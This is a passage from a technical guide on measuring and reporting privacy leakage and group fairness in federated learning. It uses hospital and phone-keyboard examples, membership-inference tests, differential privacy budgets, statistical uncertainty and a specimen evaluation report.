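| Secondary metrics | Each group's true and false positive rates; reconstruction tests | Canaries; accuracy on the worst-served phones |

### The hospital network

Suppose a few hospitals train a model to find lung cancer, using scans of patients whose doctors suspect they have it. The contractor that runs the server receives every hospital's update, so the privacy test has to run the membership attack on those updates as well as on the finished model. The network should report the results for each hospital separately, because an average could hide one hospital whose patients are easy to identify. A small hospital may have too few scans to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, and would then need to use a higher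 rate.

A hospital network concerned about missed diagnoses can choose the wrong model if it relies on the global equal opportunity gap, even though that metric covers every patient in the network. Suppose two of the hospitals each test two models on 100 women and 100 men with cancer.

| Cancers found | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, women | 90 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Hospital 1, men | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
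| Hospital 2, women | 70 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Hospital 2, men | 90 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Largest local gap | 20 points | 4 points |
| Global gap | 0 | 4 points |
| All cancers found | 320 of 400 | 332 of 400 |

The global gap favours Model 1 because the two hospitals' gaps cancel out. But Model 1 misses 30% of cancers among women at hospital 2, and its better results for women at hospital 1 don't help them. Hospital 2 is responsible for their care, so the local gap is the right one to compare. It favours Model 2, which also finds more cancers overall. The network still needs the individual rates to check that the smaller gap doesn't come from levelling down. These rates show that Model 2 finds fewer cancers among women at hospital 1 and men at hospital 2, which those hospitals should know before they agree to use it.

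Ranking systems by privacy budget can mislead the network in a similar way. Suppose one system has an epsilon of 2 and the server adds the noise, while another has an epsilon of 8 and each hospital adds noise before it sends anything. Both budgets cover all of a patient's records. The first system would rank higher, although only the second protects patients from the contractor.

### The phone keyboard

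A keyboard trained on private messages can reveal them through its model updates. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the model that Google's Gboard used to suggest the next word. They recovered with high accuracy the words a person had typed, and could often reconstruct whole sentences.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty keyboard models that Google trained with client-level privacy guarantees. An earlier Google study had tested a production model with canaries but gave no formal guarantee. A strong guarantee for its training method would have required the server to choose phones uniformly at random, which it cannot do because phones are often unavailable. The newer method does not need random selection and instead limits how often each phone takes part, using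 a timer on the phone to make it wait between rounds.

Xu and colleagues state the guarantees in terms of rho, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. As with epsilon, a smaller rho is stricter. For Gaussian noise, mu is the square root of twice rho, so these values correspond to a mu of about 0.6 to 2. An attacker trying to tell whether a phone took part, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, could have a true positive rate of at most 0.7% for the strictest model and 14% for the loosest.

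Google trains a separate model for each combination of language and location, and the number of phones affects how strong the privacy guarantee can be. With 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 rounds and a population of 1 million, a phone can wait at most 153 rounds before taking part again, so it may take part about 20 times. In the largest population, about 16.6 million phones, it would take part at most twice. Taking part more often weakens the guarantee unless engineers add more noise. Speakers of less common languages may therefore get weaker protection, so a company should report the privacy budget for each model instead of one figure for the whole keyboard.

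Google's main measure of usefulness during training is how often the model's first suggestion is the word the person typed, counting only words in its vocabulary. Google groups phones only by language and location, so it can calculate this accuracy for each of those groups but cannot calculate a gap between ethnic groups. Collecting the ethnic origin of millions of people to check for slightly worse word suggestions would probably do more harm than it prevented. Accuracy on the worst-served phones is a partial substitute. It could show that the keyboard works badly for some people, such as speakers of a dialect, but not who they are.

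The company might also choose the wrong system if it tested for leaks with single messages. Suppose it adds secret phrases to the training data as canaries and checks whether the finished model can complete them. System P has a record-level epsilon of 1, and system Q has a client-level epsilon of 8, as in the earlier comparison of privacy units. The results in the table are invented.

| Canary phrases recovered, out of 1,000 | System P | System Q |
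|---|---|---|
| Each phrase typed once | 0 | 12 |
| Each phrase typed 50 times on one phone | 620 | 15 |

The company should choose System Q, even though System P has the smaller epsilon, because the harm concerns a person's typing over months. People type their address or a family member's name repeatedly, and Q's limit covers all the copies together, while P's applies to each copy separately. P looks safer if each phrase appears only once.

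*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that the position and spacing of canaries, and the other canaries around them, can change how exposed they are even when the number of repetitions stays the same. The prompt can also affect the result, because a model may repeat a secret that the prompt already contains without having memorised it. A company that compares two keyboards should therefore use the same canaries and the same test for both, and check that the ranking holds when it rearranges the canaries.

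A choice of metrics can also go out of date. CNIL recommends that providers regularly check their analysis against new attacks, and a change in the system can matter just as much. For example, anyone evaluating the secure hardware that Google introduced in 2026 would have to revisit the first decision and consider what someone could see if the hardware failed.

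## Reporting results so that a ranking can be checked

A federation has to report its results in enough detail for someone else to recompute the ranking. Publishing the code may not be enough. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) notes that researchers who ran one version of LiRA with its authors' code got significantly lower accuracy than the original paper reported.

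### What a report needs

| | What to report | What a reader can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | What the attacker sees and knows | Tell whether the result concerns the server, a client or an outsider |
| Privacy | The attack, how the evaluator adapted it to the defence, and how it set its threshold | Judge whether a low score could come from a weak attack |
| Privacy | The full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with the numbers of members and non-members | Compare the systems at any false positive rate |
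| Privacy | Epsilon, delta, the privacy unit, who adds the noise and which releases the budget covers | Compare two budgets on the same terms |
| Fairness | For each group at each client, how many people are qualified and unqualified, and how many of each the model selects | Recalculate any group fairness metric |
| Fairness | The decision threshold, and both local and global gaps | See whether the ranking depends on the threshold or the level |
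| Both | The primary metric, and when the evaluator chose it | Rule out a choice made to suit the results |
| Both | Accuracy beside every figure, and the result of every training run | Spot a useless model or a lucky run |

The axes matter because false positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of a linear axis but three fifths of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.001% to 100%.

An evaluator who sets an attack's threshold using the target model's own membership labels makes the attack look more reliable than it is. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA against CIFAR-10 models trained with precautions against overfitting, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. When they used those labels to set the threshold, every record the attack flagged was a member. When they set it on shadow models instead, as an outsider would have to, average precision was 91% if one in ten candidates was a member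 and 67% if one in a hundred was.

Training and test loss are worth reporting next to accuracy because a high ratio of test loss to training loss can indicate leakage before anyone runs an attack. In the same study, the precautions barely changed test accuracy (93.6% without them, 94.1% with them), but the loss ratio fell from 71 to 1.9, and LiRA's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%.

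### Stating a privacy budget

For *We Need a Standard* (2025), Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed 12 differential privacy specialists about what organisations should disclose. They agreed that epsilon, delta and the privacy unit are all vital. In one case, a confusing statement of the unit led other researchers to think a guarantee was weaker than it was, and the people who released the data had to clarify it. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of systems that answer questions from stored documents, adds that a reader must know which operations the budget counts and which outputs it covers. Otherwise, a federation could quote the budget for one round as if it covered the whole training run.

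Epsilons are also comparable only at the same delta. The same Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of 4.4 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and about 6.5 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰.

A single pair of epsilon and delta can still put systems in the wrong order. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance. For example, Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1 looks much safer than Gaussian noise of the same variance, which has an epsilon of about 2.9 at a delta of 0.00001. But at a false positive rate of 15%, the best attack finds 41% of members under the Laplace noise and 37% under the Gaussian.

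One proposal is to convert a guarantee, at a stated false positive rate, to the epsilon that would allow the same true positive rate with a delta of zero. The US Census Bureau published an epsilon of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, at a delta of one in ten billion. That pair alone allows an attack with a true positive rate of almost 100% at a 1% false positive rate. The underlying guarantee allows about 70%, which converts to an epsilon of 4.25. The converted figure is easier to compare with existing advice, but it depends on the false positive rate (it is 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%), so the evaluator has to choose that rate in advance.

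### What thirteen records can establish

In NIST's soybean exercise, the simplified LiRA and Bertoli's combined attack appeared to swap ranks when noise was added. With at most one false alarm among 103 non-members, the simplified LiRA found 12 of the 13 members without noise, and the combined attack found 6. At epsilon 200, under the same limit, the simplified LiRA found none and the combined attack found 4.

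The exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence interval shows how uncertain each rate is. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses it for true positive rates. If an attack finds 4 of 13 members, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate at which it would find 4 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true rate at which it would find 4 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

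| Members found | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 13 | 0% | 0% to 25% |
| 4 of 13 | 31% | 9% to 61% |
| 6 of 13 | 46% | 19% to 75% |
| 12 of 13 | 92% | 64% to 99.8% |

An attack that found nobody could therefore have a true rate of up to 25%.

Since both attacks faced the same 13 members, a *paired* test is the right way to compare them. It ignores members that both attacks found or both missed. If the attacks are equally good, each remaining member is as likely to have been found by one as by the other, like a coin toss. At epsilon 200, only the combined attack found the four remaining members. The chance of a result this one-sided, in either direction, is

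p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

Neither the combined attack's lead nor the reversal is statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. To reach that threshold, at least six members would have to fall on one side and none on the other.

The comparison without noise is also unclear, because Bertoli does not say which members each attack found. If the simplified LiRA found all six that the combined attack did, p is 0.03. If the combined attack found the one member that LiRA missed, then LiRA alone found seven members, the combined attack alone found one, and p is 0.07. A list of results for each record would show which p-value is correct.

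There is much better evidence that the model at epsilon 200 leaks than that one attack is better than the other. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) tests whether an attack beats random selection. The same idea applies here. If five records were picked at random from the 116, the chance that at least four would be members is about 0.0005.

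Bertoli also compared accuracies on the blind test of 73 records, using a test meant for two separate samples even though both attacks were run on the same records. At epsilon 200, his attack was right on 28 records and the runner-up on 21, and he called the two accuracies statistically indistinguishable. A paired test could give a p-value from 0.016 to about 0.39, depending on how many records both attacks got right.

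### How many records a measurement needs

With fewer than 1,000 non-members, a single false alarm puts the measured false positive rate above 0.1%. The measured rate can be 0.1% or less only if there are no false alarms, and even that does not prove that the true rate is so low.

| Non-members | False alarms | 95% interval for the true false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0 | 0% to 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
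| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

A thousand non-members are the minimum, and 10,000 give a usable estimate. A hospital with only a few hundred should report results at a higher false positive rate, such as 5%, and say why.

Small clients cause a similar problem for fairness. Suppose a model finds exactly 80% of qualified people in both groups at each of 50 clients, so that every true gap is zero. Chance alone would produce roughly these equal opportunity gaps:

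| Qualified people per group at each client | Average measured gap | Typical largest gap among the 50 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 points | 40 to 50 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 4.5 points |

Measuring one such gap to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 500 qualified people in each group.

Small samples can reverse the direction of a gap. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) tested models that predict people's occupations. Among surgeons, the gap in true positive rates between women and men favoured one sex in most samples of 10,000 or 20,000 people, but the other sex in some. The paper recommends the demographic parity gap for small samples because it uses more of the data. However, a hospital cannot use that gap to find out which group's illnesses a model misses more often.

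*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends publishing a confidence interval for each group's rate instead of only the difference between groups. Comparing groups also requires an interval for the difference itself, because two groups' intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. For very small groups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against the *bootstrap*, a common method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data.

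Some evaluators avoid noisy gaps by leaving out small groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) objects that this may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. It offers a correction that removes the part of the measured disparity caused by sampling noise. Even with this correction, the report should give each small group's count. If a count could identify someone, the report should merge groups and say so.

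### Testing whether a ranking holds

A confidence interval for one trained model does not show whether the same method would win again. An evaluator can test this in five steps:

1. Train every system several times, with new random seeds and new divisions of the data, using the same seeds and divisions for each system.
2. Calculate the primary metric for every run and count how often each system wins.
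3. Recalculate the ranking at other reasonable thresholds.
4. Recalculate it with the secondary metrics.
5. Report how well the rankings agree, and name the pairs of systems that change places.

Repeated runs need to vary both the random seed and the division of the data. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), dividing text unevenly among clients hardly changed the average loss of the trained language models, but the standard deviation between runs rose from about 0.001 to 0.02, mainly because each run divided the text differently. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of corals, changing the seed caused as much variation as changing the division. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests combining these sources of uncertainty by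 retraining with different seeds and training data, bootstrapping the test set each time, and taking one interval from all the results.

A few runs may not be enough to support a ranking. *MedFL-Stress* (2026) trained four federated methods to outline brain tumours, five times each. q-FedAvg did best at the worst-served client, but its lead over federated averaging could easily be chance (p = 0.436). The only significant difference in the main comparison involved a method that did worse than federated averaging. With five runs, even a method that wins every time reaches only p = 0.06 in a simple count of wins.

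How a report summarises its runs can also change which system ranks first. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator 25 times, each with a different seed, and sampled from each trained version ten times. The version with the best single score did not have the best average.

A report on several systems can give Kendall's rank correlation between two rankings. Suppose one metric ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs, so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Even with a correlation this high, the two rankings put different systems first, and a federation choosing one system needs to know that.

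Fairness metrics often disagree. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found that methods that reduced the difference in error rates between groups often made three other fairness metrics worse. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) warns of "fairness hacking", which means making a discriminating model look fair just by changing how it is evaluated. To prevent this, it proposes a *multiverse analysis*, which calculates the results for many combinations of reasonable choices. If system A has the smaller gap between groups in 22 of 24 combinations, a reader can see how little the ranking depends on those choices and which two combinations reverse it.

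Rankings of individual records need the same test. When Jebreel and Sánchez changed only the seed, two runs of LiRA agreed on about half of the records that either flagged, but twelve runs agreed on only 7.6% of the records that any of them flagged. Their ranking of all records by exposure was more stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between runs, where 1 means identical order.

### Models with nearly equal accuracy

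Retraining can produce models that are about equally accurate but treat people differently, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* examines this by retraining 400 models for each set-up, varying the random starting weights, the number of rounds and the number of clients in each round.

In a federation, "equally accurate" has several meanings. In the study's example, two models' accuracies differ by 0.1 percentage points at a client with 1,000 records, by 0.1 points at a second client with 500, and by 0.3 points at a third with 500. The average difference, weighted by records, is 0.15 points, so with a limit of 0.2 the models count as equally accurate over the federation but not at the third client. On US census data, the researchers found no set of models whose accuracies matched at 90% of clients, even with a limit of 4 points.

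The 50 models described earlier had nearly equal overall accuracy, but the demographic parity gap between women and men at a single client often differed from the gap over the whole federation. On Dutch census data, the fairest models were usually about as accurate as the most accurate one, but at one client the fairest model was the least accurate. Training each method once and comparing the gaps may therefore amount to comparing two arbitrary models.

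The study also measures how often such models disagree about individual people. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one model gives a different answer from a baseline model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that would change if one of the models replaced the baseline. If one model changes the answers for 5 of 100 patients and another changes them for 5 others, discrepancy is 5% and ambiguity is 10%.

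The study's federated formula for discrepancy understates it. The server multiplies each client's figure by that client's share of the records and keeps the largest product. With 20 equally large clients, the result cannot exceed 5%, even if a new model changed every answer. This error probably explains at least part of the much higher discrepancy the researchers found on pooled data. They suggest instead that the federated ways of selecting models make predictions less volatile. To get the correct figure, the server should add up each model's changed answers over all clients and take the largest total.

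Multiplicity lets a federation choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. It should choose the model using data from one set of people and report the fairness gap on another, because the smallest of 50 measured gaps is probably small partly by luck.

### Common misleading practices

| Practice | Correction |
|---|---|
| Choosing the false positive rate after seeing the ROC curve | Name the rate first, then publish the whole curve |
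| Attacking a new defence with an unadapted attack | Adapt the attack and describe the changes |
| Comparing epsilons with different units or deltas | Convert both to the same unit and delta, or compare trade-off functions |
| Reporting the best run of one system and the average of another | Summarise every system's runs in the same way |
| Tuning the new method more than its competitors | Give each method the same number of trials |
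| Averaging the clients' gaps and calling the result global | Calculate the global gap from pooled counts |
| Treating "no significant difference" as "equally fair" | Give the interval, so that readers can see how large the gap might be |
| Publishing only a combined score | Report each measure separately |

### A specimen report

The hospitals, systems and figures in this example are invented.

Three hospitals are choosing between two systems that detect eye disease in photographs. System P trains without privacy noise, while in system Q each hospital adds it during training.

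Before testing, the hospitals chose two primary metrics: the true positive rate of membership inference at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the largest local equal opportunity gap between women and men. They also fixed the decision threshold at 0.5 and agreed to publish detailed counts from the first of ten training runs.

The privacy test assumes that the attacker is the server, which sees every hospital's updates. The attack is LiRA with 128 shadow models, which are trained with Q's noise when Q is the target. The attack sets its thresholds using the shadow models. The test uses 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, with one photograph per patient.

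| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | 420 (4.2%; interval 3.8% to 4.6%) | 30 (0.3%; interval 0.2% to 0.4%) |
| Members found at a 1% false positive rate | 1,100 (11%) | 180 (1.8%) |
| Privacy budget for one patient, covering all updates | None | Epsilon 6, delta 0.00001 |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 88.3% |

*Fairness.* Both systems judged the same patients.

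| | P: ill patients found | Q: ill patients found | P: healthy patients flagged | Q: healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, women | 344 of 400 | 332 of 400 | 80 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 |
| Hospital 1, men | 340 of 400 | 328 of 400 | 82 of 1,000 | 92 of 1,000 |
| Hospital 2, women | 336 of 400 | 316 of 400 | 78 of 1,000 | 88 of 1,000 |
| Hospital 2, men | 344 of 400 | 332 of 400 | 80 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 |
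| Hospital 3, women | 33 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 8 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Hospital 3, men | 34 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 8 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The largest local gap is 2.5 points for P and 12.5 points for Q, both at hospital 3. The global gaps are 0.6 points for P and 2.0 points for Q. Hospital 3 has only 40 ill patients in each group, so the interval for Q's gap there is wide, running from 31 points in favour of men to 6 points in favour of women. Among the ill women there, P found seven that Q missed, and Q found two that P missed (p = 0.18).

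Across the ten runs, each with a new seed and a new split into training and test data, Q leaked less than P every time. P's largest local gap was smaller than Q's in seven of them.

*Result.* Q leaks less to the server. P is more accurate and found 62 more of the 1,680 ill patients. P also had the smaller gaps in the first run, but the data does not establish which system is fairer. Hospital 3 will test both systems on more patients before the hospitals decide.
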